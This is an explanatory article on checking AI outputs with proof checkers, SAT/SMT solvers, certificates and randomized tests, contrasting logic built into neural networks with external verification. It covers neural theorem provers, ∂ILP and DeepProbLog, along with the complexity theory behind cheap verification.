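# Checking AI outputs with proof checkers, compilers and solvers

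## Two places to put logic in an AI system

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit logic. A neural network learns numerical weights from examples and returns the output those weights make most likely. A symbolic system starts from statements in a formal language, such as "Socrates is human" and "every human is mortal", and derives new statements from them by fixed rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the name only for approaches that combine a neural network with symbolic components such as solvers or logical rules.

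*Symbolic Reasoning Methods in Neural Architectures and Large Language Models* (Barua, Das and colleagues, 2025) explains that traditional symbolic reasoners can guarantee that they derive no false conclusions, but only within a body of facts and rules written by hand. They cope badly with knowledge that is incomplete, noisy or in ordinary language. Large language models, the networks behind current chatbots, can work with ordinary language but offer no guarantee that a particular answer follows from any facts or rules.

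Researchers have classified combinations of neural networks and logic in many ways. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a scale of six types, from conventional networks to a complete fusion of network and logic that, according to the scale's author, no existing system had reached. Later taxonomies use other criteria, and none is generally accepted. For anyone who has to trust an output, a cruder division is enough for most purposes. Designers can put the logic inside the model, where it does some of the reasoning, or outside, where it checks the model's output.

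### Inside the model, outside it, and in between

The simplest way to put logic inside a network is to penalize it during training for breaking a rule. Suppose a driving network must stop whenever it detects a pedestrian. Its designers write the rule as a formula, measure how much probability the network gives to "pedestrian ahead, keep driving", and add that probability to the error that training reduces. After enough examples, the network should break the rule less often. More ambitious designs, known as differentiable logic, rewrite logical inference as smooth functions that training can adjust.

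*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between encouraging compliance with a rule and enforcing it. A training penalty only encourages compliance, because training can accept a broken rule in exchange for some other gain, and the penalty doesn't guarantee compliance on later inputs. A separate layer that tests each output against a formal rule can enforce the rule by refusing outputs that break it.

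That distinction does not exactly match the one between inside and outside, because engineers can build some constraints into a network's structure. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, mention the standard final layer that forces a set of numbers to behave as probabilities. They consider this sufficient for continuous conditions of that sort, but not for discrete puzzles such as Sudoku, because training then relies on a smooth approximation of the rules, and rounding the result back to whole digits can reintroduce violations.

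Putting logic outside the model doesn't change the network. The model writes a proof or a program, and separate software accepts or rejects the finished text.

In an intermediate arrangement, a language model translates a question into formal facts and rules, and an external solver derives the answer. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind on problems in law, medicine and formal mathematics. On multi-step problems in law and mathematics, using a solver for the derivation raised accuracy by up to 35 percentage points over methods in which the model reasoned in text or retrieved passages. The solver guarantees only that the answer follows from the facts and rules it is given, so if the model misreads a contract, the solver can validly derive a wrong answer.

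### What "scaled" means

One view of this history is that logic scaled where it checked outputs already in a formal language (proofs, programs, the answers of solvers) and stayed small where designers used it to replace the network's own reasoning. The in-between systems don't fit a careless version of this view, because they replace the network's derivation with that of an ordinary solver outside the network, with some success.

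The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. He expects the hard part to become stating correctly what the proof should establish.

The claim that logic inside the network stayed small is more contested. Marra and colleagues list "cannot scale" among the misconceptions about their field. They grant that many designs must repeatedly add up the probabilities of all the true/false assignments that satisfy a formula. Computing this sum exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But they argue that approximations often suffice, and they cite protein-design work that trained on samples with several thousand interacting amino acids.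 It is therefore safer to say that logic inside the network has stayed small so far than that it cannot scale.

"Scaled" can mean several things, one of which is handling large problems. Marra and colleagues note that solvers for true/false formulas handle problems with millions of variables. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core of 8,700 lines of code whose correctness proof, as of 2009, was 200,000 lines long. The proof checker could process a proof of that length, but writing it took 20 person-years, which is why large verified systems stayed rare.

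Lean is a language for writing proofs that a machine can check. The Lean project reports more than 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extension and more than 9,000 public code repositories that depend on the language. These figures are only a rough guide to how widely Lean is used, because they are self-reported and the number of installations is not the number of users.

The last meaning is growth with model capability, where a stronger model gets more out of the arrangement without anyone redesigning the logic. An external checker meets this condition almost by construction. The same proof checker can judge a student's homework and the output of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for olympiad mathematics. Logic inside the network meets it less easily. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that well-known frameworks such as Logic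 Tensor Networks, DeepProbLog and Scallop require changes to a model's architecture or training, which limits their use with language models that somebody else has already trained.

### A sorted list

Suppose a model receives the list ⟨1, 5, 2⟩ and returns ⟨1, 2, 5⟩ as the same list in ascending order. The returned list is the *artifact*, a finished output that anyone can examine separately from whatever produced it. A *checker* is a program that accepts or rejects the artifact by fixed rules, without assuming that its producer is reliable. The *specification* is the formal statement of the conditions the artifact must satisfy. Here, it requires that no element be larger than the one after it and that the output contain exactly the elements of the input, each the same number of times.

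Gyurova (2015), in *Efficient and Proven Verification of Unreliable Hardware Executions of Classic Algorithms*, observes that most programmers checking a sorted list think of the order and forget the contents. A checker that tests only the order accepts ⟨1, 2, 4⟩. If it also tests that every output element occurs somewhere in the input, it rejects that list but still accepts ⟨1, 2, 2⟩. A checker that tests the order and compares the sums of the two lists rejects both but accepts ⟨1, 3, 4⟩, which adds up to 8, as the input does. All of these checkers lack *soundness*, the property that a checker never accepts a false claim.

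Gyurova's own checker is sound and fast. It checks that neighbouring elements of the output are in order, then builds a table of how often each element occurs. It removes the input's elements from the table one at a time, rejecting the output if an element is missing or if any remain at the end. For a list of length *n*, the work grows in proportion to *n*, while any comparison sort needs on the order of *n* log *n* steps.

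Some checkers are sound only with high probability. UC Davis' *Lecture 11* compares the contents of two lists using polynomials. The checker forms P(x) = (x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) from the input a₁, …, a_N, and forms Q(x) from the output in the same way. The two polynomials are identical exactly when the lists have the same contents. The checker evaluates both at a random number *r* and rejects the output if the values differ. For ⟨1, 5, 2⟩ and ⟨1, 3, 4⟩, the difference P(r) − Q(r) is −2(r − 1), which is zero only at r = 1. In general, two different polynomials of this form agree in at most N − 1 places, so if the checker draws *r* from a set of *m* numbers, it errs with probability at most (N − 1)/m.

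A checker is *complete* if it accepts every true claim of the kind it covers. Suppose the list contains dated records and the checker requires records with the same date to keep their original order, although the specification does not. This checker is incomplete because it will reject some correct answers, but it will accept no wrong ones. In Gyurova's setting, overclocked and therefore error-prone machines do the sorting, and a reliable machine repeats the work after a rejection, so rejecting a correct answer only wastes time.

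A producer can also make checking easier by supplying a *certificate*, extra data that lets the checker confirm an answer without finding it again. Along with the sorted list ⟨1, 2, 5⟩, the model might send the elements' original positions, ⟨1, 3, 2⟩. The checker can then confirm that each position appears once and that the elements match, without a table of counts. This help matters more for problems other than sorting, where it adds little. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of the greatest common divisor. If a program returns 6 for the numbers 12 and 18, two divisions show that 6 divides both, but they don't rule out a larger common divisor. The certificate is the pair −1 and 1, since 6 = (−1)·12 + 1·18. Any number that divides 12 and 18 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger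 than 6.

Alkassar and colleagues state what the designer of such a checker has to prove. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *w* for the certificate:

φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

If the input is permitted (φ) and the certificate passes the test (W), the output satisfies the specification (ψ). The designer proves this once, for all inputs and outputs, and must also show that the checker program implements W.

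### Why the producer's reliability drops out

That formula doesn't refer to the producer, so an accepted answer is equally correct whether the list came from a good model, a bad one or a faulty chip.

The weaker the producer, the more the reliability of accepted answers depends on the checker being sound. Suppose the producer is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts every right answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then p / (p + f(1 − p)). If the checker is sound, *f* is zero and every accepted answer is right, even if the producer rarely succeeds. If attempts are independent, a producer that is right 90% of the time needs about 1.1 attempts per accepted answer on average, and one that is right 1% of the time needs about 100. If the checker instead accepts 1% of wrong answers, 99.9% of accepted answers are still right with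 the first producer, but only about 50% are with the second.

For the same reason, a high average score cannot replace a check. Kong and colleagues point out that a user cannot tell from even 99.9% accuracy whether the answer on the screen is correct. They cite SATNet, a network with a smoothed form of logic inside it, which solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles like those it had trained on but only 3.2% of puzzles with fewer digits filled in. A sound Sudoku checker would have rejected about 97 of every 100 answers to the sparser puzzles, so users would have received few solutions, but all of them would have been valid.

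Mathematicians and engineers already rely on this division. *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026) describes a computer search for algebraic counterexamples. The search code may miss an example or produce a file that Lean rejects, but it cannot make Lean accept a false theorem. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified proof checker for small programs that run inside Linux. Its developers wrote their Lean proofs with help from Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon, but they rely on neither for correctness, because Lean checks every proof.

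The *trusted computing base* is everything that must be correct for an accepted result to be true. For the sorted list, it includes the checker, the compiler that translated it, the machine that runs it, the routine that reads the model's answer, and a faithful copy of the input. It does not include the model. A small base is easier to inspect, but even a small program can be wrong. When Alkassar and colleagues formalised a one-page checker from LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms, they found that it omitted a necessary test. A producer that searches for such gaps is more dangerous than one that errs at random, because *f* then no longer stays fixed. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* accordingly groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately deceptive ones.

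### The main tools

A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, is software that checks mathematical statements and proofs that people or programs have written in a formal language. Only a small part of it, the *kernel*, determines whether a proof is accepted. Isabelle's kernel, for example, provides a few rules for constructing theorems, and every automatic method in the system has to use those rules.

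A *SAT solver* decides whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. For "(a or b) and (not a or b)" it might return b = true, which anyone can confirm by substitution. If the solver reports that no assignment works, there is nothing to substitute, so the user needs a different kind of certificate.

An *SMT solver*, such as Z3 or cvc5, extends a SAT solver with theories of arithmetic, arrays, bit-vectors (the fixed-length numbers inside a computer) and the like. For example, it can show that no numbers satisfy x < 3, y < 4 and x + y > 10 together.

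A *program verifier*, such as Dafny or Verus, checks code against a specification. The programmer annotates the code with what each part assumes and guarantees. The tool turns the annotations into logical formulas that must hold if the code is correct, and usually sends them to an SMT solver.

These tools require very different amounts of trust. *From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026), on the protection of cryptographic hardware, replaces solver runs over 2²⁵ instances with general theorems in Lean. The solver runs required trust in Z3 and cvc5, which each have hundreds of thousands of lines of code that nobody has formally verified. The core theorems require trust in Lean's kernel, although one concrete application also depends on Lean's compiler.

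## Why logic built into neural networks stayed small

Research on differentiable logic was most active in the years just before large language models took over. Barua and colleagues describe it as an intermediate phase between classical logic systems and those models. Its designers replaced yes-or-no steps with ones that could partly succeed, so that slight improvements from small adjustments could be measured during training. But an ordinary proof search is practical largely because most attempts fail immediately. When almost every step succeeds to some degree, the system has to keep track of attempts it would otherwise have dropped.

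### Neural theorem provers

*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) starts from Prolog, a programming language that proves a query by working backwards. Suppose a knowledge base holds the facts fatherOf(ABE, HOMER) and parentOf(HOMER, BART), and a rule that X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. To prove grandfatherOf(ABE, BART), Prolog looks for a fact or a rule's conclusion that uses the name grandfatherOf. It finds the rule, substitutes ABE for X and BART for Y, and tries to prove the two conditions in turn. The query grandpaOf(ABE, BART) fails at once because nothing in the knowledge base uses the name grandpaOf.

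A neural theorem prover gives every name a vector, which is a list of trainable numbers. It compares two names by computing exp(−‖u − v‖) from their vectors u and v, rather than testing whether the names are identical. The result is 1 if the vectors coincide and approaches 0 as they move apart. A proof's score is that of its weakest match, so if grandpaOf and grandfatherOf have a similarity of 0.9, the second query now succeeds through the rule with a score of 0.9. The prover returns the score of the highest-scoring proof. Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers those of made-up facts. Each known fact is hidden while the prover derives it from the others. The prover can also learn new rules, but the designer must supply their shape, such as "r(X, Y) if s(X, Z) and t(Z, Y)" with r, s and t left open.

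The similarity never reaches zero, so the grandpaOf query also matches parentOf(HOMER, BART), though poorly. Rocktäschel and Riedel explain that a match fails outright only when two statements have different numbers of arguments or when a proof would be circular, so the network has to represent every possible proof up to a preset depth. If each goal has K soft matches, a chain of d goals has about K^d paths.

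Kinship, one of the four benchmarks, has 10,686 facts about 26 relations among 104 people. Training used 80% of the facts, or about 8,500. If each condition of a two-condition rule can match any of these, the rule has about 8,500², or 73 million, paths through the facts alone. Exact matching would leave about three, because each combination of a relation and a first person occurs in three training facts on average. By the second condition both people are fixed, so the prover only has to look up one fact.

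The other benchmarks were smaller still. Countries has 1,158 facts about the location of 244 countries, Nations has 2,565 facts and UMLS, a medical vocabulary, has 6,529. Even at this size, the prover on its own beat ComplEx only on Nations and on the hardest version of Countries. ComplEx is a purely neural method that scores each possible fact separately. On Kinship the prover's mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, was 0.60, against 0.81 for ComplEx. When Rocktäschel and Riedel trained the vectors jointly with ComplEx, the prover reached 0.80 on Kinship and beat ComplEx on UMLS, 0.93 to 0.89. It also produced rules that people can read, for example that a place located in a region is also located in whatever contains that region. Rocktäschel and Riedel left larger knowledge bases as an open problem.

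### Differentiable rule learning

Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples. Traditional systems look for rules that imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so a single mislabelled example can make them fail. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) introduced a differentiable version, ∂ILP, that tolerates some mislabelled examples.

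One of their examples has four points joined by arrows, a → b → c → d. The system is given the arrows, written p(X, Y), and has to learn q(X, Y), which means "Y can be reached from X". It first lists every rule that fits one of two templates, leaving out duplicates and useless rules. The first template allows only p in the conditions and no extra variables, which leaves 8 rules. The second allows one extra variable and requires q itself to appear in the conditions, which leaves 58. Each definition of q combines one rule from each list, so there are 8 × 58 = 464 possible definitions, each with a trainable weight.

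The system then applies all 464 definitions to the known facts and averages their conclusions according to the weights. It repeats this for three rounds, compares the result with the labels and adjusts the weights. One definition that fits all the examples is "q(X, Y) if p(X, Y)" together with "q(X, Y) if p(X, Z) and q(Z, Y)".

Here the cost lies mainly in memory, because the system keeps a truth value for every statement that its vocabulary can express. Let c be the number of objects, r the number of relations, t the number of rounds and M the number of candidate definitions. With relations of two arguments there are n = r·c² + 1 statements, one of which is a dummy that is always false. Adding the two largest items in Evans and Grefenstette's analysis gives

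n · M · (2t + 3c)

stored numbers. For the four points, that is 33 × 464 × 18, or about 276,000. For 100 points and the same templates it is 2.8 billion, about 11 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and for 1,000 points it is about 11 terabytes.

Evans and Grefenstette first tried a smaller design with one weight per rule, which would need only 66 weights here. They reluctantly gave it up because it got stuck on harder tasks. The larger design could get stuck too. They tested it on 20 small tasks about arithmetic, lists, family trees and graphs, with 200 random starting points for each. It solved 11 of the tasks from every starting point, but it learned "divisible by 3" from only 10% of starting points and "divisible by 5" from 14%. They point out that a user can run the system many times and keep the result with the lowest training error.

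∂ILP learned rules that hold well beyond its training data. It learned a rule for "divisible by 3" from the numbers 0 to 6, and the rule is correct for integers of any size. When Evans and Grefenstette mislabelled 10% of the examples in six of the tasks, the mean squared error stayed at or below 0.065. But they did not try the larger standard datasets, such as Mutagenesis and IMDB, or allow relations with three arguments, because both needed too much memory. Metagol, a conventional system without a neural network, solved 17 of the 20 tasks within the same 24-hour limit and could handle some problems too large for ∂ILP.

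### DeepProbLog and the cost of counting

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) kept the logic of ProbLog, an existing language in which facts have probabilities, and let neural networks supply some of those probabilities.

In their best-known task, the system receives two images of handwritten digits, labelled only with the sum of the digits. A programmer writes the rule for addition, and a network of 44,000 parameters gives ten probabilities for each image, one per digit. If the label is 13, six pairs of digits fit, from (4, 9) to (9, 4). The system multiplies the two probabilities within each pair and adds the six products. This is *weighted model counting*, the sum over satisfying assignments that is #P-hard to compute exactly in general. Training raises the total, and the network gradually learns to recognise single digits without labels for individual digits.

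To compute such totals, DeepProbLog collects the rules and facts relevant to the query and rewrites them as one true/false formula. It then compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications and evaluates the circuit from the bottom up. Evaluation is quick relative to the circuit's size, but van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022) point out in *A-NeSI* that the circuit is not guaranteed to be small.

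The number of possible labelings grows quickly with N when a network adds two N-digit numbers from images of their digits. Each of the 2N images has ten possible labels, so there are 10^(2N) ways to label them all. At most 10^N of these fit the sum, which is known during training.

| Digits per number | Ways to label the images | Most that fit one sum | Steps when adding by columns |
|---|---|---|---|
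| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | 100 million | 10,000 | 700 |
| 15 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 2,900 |

Van Krieken and colleagues write that exact inference for 15 digits would require listing about 10¹⁵ options per query. Listing does require that many, but a program can also compute the exact result by working from right to left, as in addition by hand, and keeping only the probability of a carry. Each digit position then has at most 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, which gives the figures in the last column of the table. DeepProbLog's program for longer numbers assembles each number before adding, which keeps the system from finding this shortcut. Digit addition therefore illustrates what happens when a system cannot find the structure of a problem, but it doesn't prove that every exact method must fail at 15 digits. The #P-hardness result implies that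 no general method is likely to find such a shortcut every time.

Manhaeve and colleagues' tests were small. They trained the system on single digits and tested it on three-digit numbers, where accuracy fell somewhat because errors in reading the digits accumulated. In another task, the system learned when to swap neighbouring elements in a sorting program. Training took 11 seconds with lists of two elements and 245 seconds with lists of six. An earlier differentiable system took 61 seconds for two elements and 390 for three on the same type of processor.

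### What faster versions gave up

Most later systems save time by considering only some of the possibilities. In *Differentiable Reasoning on Large Knowledge Bases and Natural Language*, Minervini, Bošnjak and colleagues (2019) introduced greedy neural theorem provers, which follow only the most promising matches. If a prover keeps ten matches per goal, a rule with two conditions has 100 paths instead of the 73 million on Kinship. Minervini and colleagues report the same accuracy as the original provers with a fraction of the computation, and competitive results on large datasets.

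In his thesis, *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), Rocktäschel called the original prover "only a first proposal" and suggested training a model to choose promising rules. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) does this with a component that generates a few rules for each goal. Rule learning changed in a similar way with dNL-ILP, a successor of ∂ILP that learns the contents of rules directly instead of searching through candidates from restrictive templates, according to *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI* (2021).

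The provers lost a form of completeness by taking these shortcuts. A low score from the original prover meant that no good proof existed up to its preset depth with the current vectors and rules. A greedy prover may return a low score only because it dropped the match that began the best proof.

A-NeSI approximates probabilities instead of computing them exactly. Van Krieken and colleagues generate random sets of digit probabilities, draw digits from them, add the digits by ordinary arithmetic and train a second network to predict the sum from the probabilities. This network then replaces the exact count while the network that reads the digits learns. It predicts the sum one digit at a time, so for 15-digit numbers it needs 152 outputs instead of about 2 × 10¹⁵. They report that A-NeSI could add two 15-digit numbers, where competing systems had managed 4 digits. They also report an increase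 from 4 × 4 to 9 × 9 grids for judging whether a Sudoku made of images is valid, and from 12 × 12 to 30 × 30 grids for finding shortest paths.

Errors in the second network bias the training of the first. The method also depends on a good choice of random probabilities for training, which van Krieken's thesis, *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), lists as a significant limitation. As the system writes out its answer, an optional symbolic rule can remove every option that could not lead to a valid result. If the sum is 13, for instance, the first digit cannot be 0, 1, 2 or 3. This restores the guarantee that the finished digits add up to the stated sum, although the network may still have misread the images. The guarantee comes from exact logic that rules out some of the network's choices, much as an external checker does.

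*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) presents a more general tool, a programming language that records how a program derived each fact and lets the user choose how much to record. One setting keeps only the k most probable proofs. If it keeps only three of the six pairs that sum to 13, the computed probability may be too low but never too high. Li, Huang and Naik tested Scallop on eight applications from the literature and report accuracy comparable to or better than that of the leading models.

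Some attempts at speed have kept inference exact. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes a "logic oracle" that can work with DeepProbLog programs. The search calls the oracle on partly completed assignments and can abandon a branch as soon as the digits chosen so far rule out the required sum. How much time this saves depends on how early branches can be ruled out in a given problem. Faster hardware also preserves exactness, but with a processor 100 times as fast, a program that lists every combination of labels can handle only one more digit per number in the same time.

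### Cost or lack of investment

Logic built into neural networks failed to grow, but this doesn't show that logic belongs outside them, because the comparison between the two approaches is confounded in more than one way.

Most of these systems were built for purposes other than assuring outputs, so how well they do that is a poor measure of their success. DeepProbLog uses the rule for addition to teach a network to read digits from images labelled only with their sums. A checker can't do that, because it can confirm that 3 + 5 = 8 but not that the first image shows a 3. Rocktäschel and Riedel wanted to fill gaps in knowledge bases, and Evans and Grefenstette wanted to learn general rules from a few noisy examples. A-NeSI comes closest to assuring outputs, since van Krieken and colleagues present its guaranteed constraints as useful in safety-critical applications.

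The two approaches also had very different resources. Companies trained large language models on much of the public internet with enormous computing power. Evans and Grefenstette gave each task up to 24 hours on a standard workstation, and Manhaeve and colleagues timed their sorting experiments on an ordinary processor. External checkers benefited from the spending on language models, which produce the outputs they check. Part of the apparent success of logic outside the network is therefore due to the language models.

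Still, lack of investment cannot be the whole explanation. Inference was computationally demanding in the first experiments with all three original designs. Rocktäschel and Riedel, and Evans and Grefenstette, both named this as a main limitation in 2017, before large language models could have drawn money away. How much extra funding would have helped depends on how quickly the computing requirements grow. For ∂ILP, memory grows with the cube of the number of objects, so going from 100 to 1,000 objects takes 1,000 times as much. That is expensive, but a large company could have paid for it. Extra funding helps very little where the growth is exponential. For example, a million times more computing power lets a plain listing of labels handle only three more digits per number.

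Neglect is a more plausible explanation for the approximate systems. A-NeSI went from 4 digits to 15 using networks that van Krieken's thesis describes as mostly simple and fully connected, and nobody can tell from experiments of that size what a much larger effort would have achieved. But investors and researchers had reasons other than fashion to look elsewhere. Someone had to write rules or templates for each new task, and purely neural methods did as well or better on some benchmarks. The plain neural theorem prover did worse than ComplEx on Kinship, a benchmark small enough for both to run.

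Exact methods are therefore limited mostly by the computation that inference requires, at least where nobody has found a shortcut like adding by columns. For approximate methods, the evidence does not show whether they stayed small because they lacked investment or because they lacked an advantage. An external checker avoids the exponential computation in either case, because it receives a finished proof and follows only one of the K^d paths.

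## When checking an answer is easier than finding it

A proof checker has less to do than a prover because finding an answer can take far more work than checking one. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers. Anyone given both primes can check them against the product in a split second, but finding the primes from the product alone is practically impossible. AI researchers call this difference in work the *generation-verification asymmetry*.

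The asymmetry between finding and checking an answer is the main reason to build a small trusted checker instead of a trusted reasoner. To trust a factoring program, a user would have to examine its number theory and code, and re-examine both with every new version, whereas checking its answer requires trusting only multiplication. The argument depends on checking taking little computation, and complexity theory describes precisely when it does.

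### Short certificates

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to answer a question grows with the length n of the input. Work counts as manageable if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Work that grows like 2ⁿ is not manageable, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows every such power.

The class NP contains the yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Formally, a question is in NP if there are a checker V, whose running time is manageable in this sense, and a polynomial p such that for every input x

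the answer is yes ⇔ some w with |w| ≤ p(|x|) makes V(x, w) accept

where |x| is the length of x. "Can this formula of true/false variables be made true?" is in NP, because an assignment that makes it true serves as w. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, but most researchers believe that they do, and in that case some answers are easy to check and hard to find.

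The definition of NP requires short certificates only for "yes" answers. To show that a formula with 100 variables can be made true, you only need to give a value for each variable. The obvious way to show that it can't is to list all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰, and show that each one fails. Claims that something never happens, such as "no 100-bit input makes this program divide by zero in its first thousand steps", often have this form. They belong to a mirror-image class called coNP. One bad input refutes such a claim, but nobody knows of a type of short certificate that could confirm every true one. If one existed, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most researchers doubt.

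Many particular claims of this kind do have short certificates. Suppose five people must split into two teams with no rivals on the same team. A is a rival of B, B of C, C of D, D of E, and E of A. The teams have to alternate around this loop, so after five steps A would have to be on both. This short loop rules out all 32 ways of dividing the five people. SAT solvers can supply clausal certificates, which are step-by-step derivations that no assignment works, but in the worst known cases these are enormously long.

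Counting is harder still. Nobody knows a short certificate that would confirm DeepProbLog's weighted counts in general, so a checker might have to repeat much of the work.

### Checking a proof and deciding whether one exists

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement. The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. In simple proof systems, the work of checking grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length. In Lean, a single step can require a long computation, so length is a less reliable guide to the work involved.

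No program can correctly decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof in a consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic. A program that tries all texts in order of length will eventually find a proof if one exists, but otherwise it will search forever. Limiting the proof's length makes the question decidable, but the search is still impractical because 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 characters.

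If a proof checker rejects a proof, the statement may still be true. Checking is fast only relative to the length of the proof, and even the shortest proof of a short statement can be too long for anyone to write down.

None of this applies to proofs in ordinary mathematical prose either. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, for eleven years before one of them found the flaw. The theorem is true, and Georges Gonthier later gave a proof that a computer has checked step by step.

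### Checking without a certificate

For some problems, a random test is enough to check an answer. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices, A and B, and returns C. Each of the n² entries of the product is a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. Faster methods exist, but nobody has found one in which the number of operations grows only as n².

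A test named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds checks C without multiplying A and B together. The checker draws a vector r of n random zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If C is the right product, the two always agree. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes n² multiplications, and the test does this three times, so for n = 1,000 it needs about three million multiplications.

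Take A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 1), the checker computes Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93), but Cr = (41, 94), so it rejects the answer. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. It catches this error exactly when the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time.

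A wrong product passes a single test with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry d in row i and column j. The i-th entry of Dr is d·r_j plus terms that don't depend on r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the values r_j = 0 and r_j = 1 can make the entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes twenty independent tests with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. Twenty tests take about 60 million multiplications, about 6% of the schoolbook method's billion.

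The bound assumes exact arithmetic, since rounding can make a correct product fail. It also assumes that the producer doesn't know r in advance. If the producer knew that r would be (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) proposed a general way to check a program's output on a particular input. According to a grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, the checker can run the suspect program on several related inputs, even if the program makes mistakes. This gives a probabilistic guarantee for one input, whereas formal verification of the program would cover all inputs in advance.

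An untrusted program that compares networks can help check its own answers. Two networks, G and H, have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The renaming is a short certificate that they are the same, but nobody knows short certificates for every pair that differs. Suppose the program answers that G and H differ. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, renames the chosen network's points at random, and runs the program to test whether the result has the same structure as G. If G and H do differ, a correct program answers "yes" exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, the renamed network gives no information about which one was chosen, so the answer matches the coin only half the time. A wrong claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty rounds.

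This method checks a "never" claim without a short certificate, but the checker needs access to the running program and can't work from a finished artifact alone. It may also reject a correct answer because the program made a mistake on one of the renamed networks.

### Programs that supply their own evidence

Blum and Kannan mainly considered ordinary programs. A *certifying algorithm* instead returns a certificate with every answer, so the checker doesn't have to call the program. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues argue that only such algorithms are satisfactory for complicated tasks.

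Their introductory example is the team problem in general form. An ordinary program returns only "possible" or "impossible", so the user can't tell from the answer whether the program works. A certifying program returns either the two teams or a closed loop of rivals with an odd number of people in it. It puts one person on the red team, that person's rivals on the blue team, their rivals on red and so on, recording which rival determined each person's team. It repeats this for anyone not connected to the first person by a chain of rivalries. It then checks every pair of rivals. If two are on the same team, it traces both back to their starting person. The two trails are either both even or both odd in length, so together with the rivalry between the pair they form an odd loop.

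The checker confirms either that every pair of rivals is split, or that the loop is odd and all its rivalries are real. The user only has to understand why an odd loop makes a division impossible. McConnell and colleagues point out that the user doesn't need to know that every impossible case contains an odd loop. The program's designer needs that theorem to be sure that a certificate will always be available.

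Practical failures prompted this work. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher announced the LEDA library in 1989, with correctness as one of its aims. In *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow (2019) acknowledge that some of its programs were wrong. One was the test for whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, which rejected some networks that can be. They say the library adopted certifying algorithms around 1995. The new test returns either a description of a drawing without crossings or a part of the network that has one of two basic undrawable shapes: five points all joined to each other, or three houses each joined to the same three wells.

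McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for most of the problems in an introductory course. They also prove that any deterministic program can be made certifying, in a weak sense, without becoming much slower, provided there is a formal proof that the program is correct. Somebody with such a proof has less need of certificates. They call the construction artificial and say that finding natural certificates is still an art.

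Checkers are usually simple enough for formal verification. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes earlier work that verified LEDA checkers with Isabelle and VCC, an automatic verifier for C programs. By 2019 Abdulaziz and colleagues had moved from verifying checkers to verifying complicated graph algorithms. Verification can therefore make a reasoner trustworthy when the reasoner is a fixed algorithm that people understand. Nobody has a comparable proof for a large language model, and each new model would need its own.

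### Learned verifiers

Most of what people ask of language models has no symbolic checker. No program can decide by fixed rules whether a summary is fair or an explanation is clear, so developers often use a second model to judge the first one's answers. Such a *learned verifier* may be a reward model, which gives each answer a score, or a language model instructed to grade answers. It can assess almost anything, but it isn't sound, which means it can accept a wrong answer.

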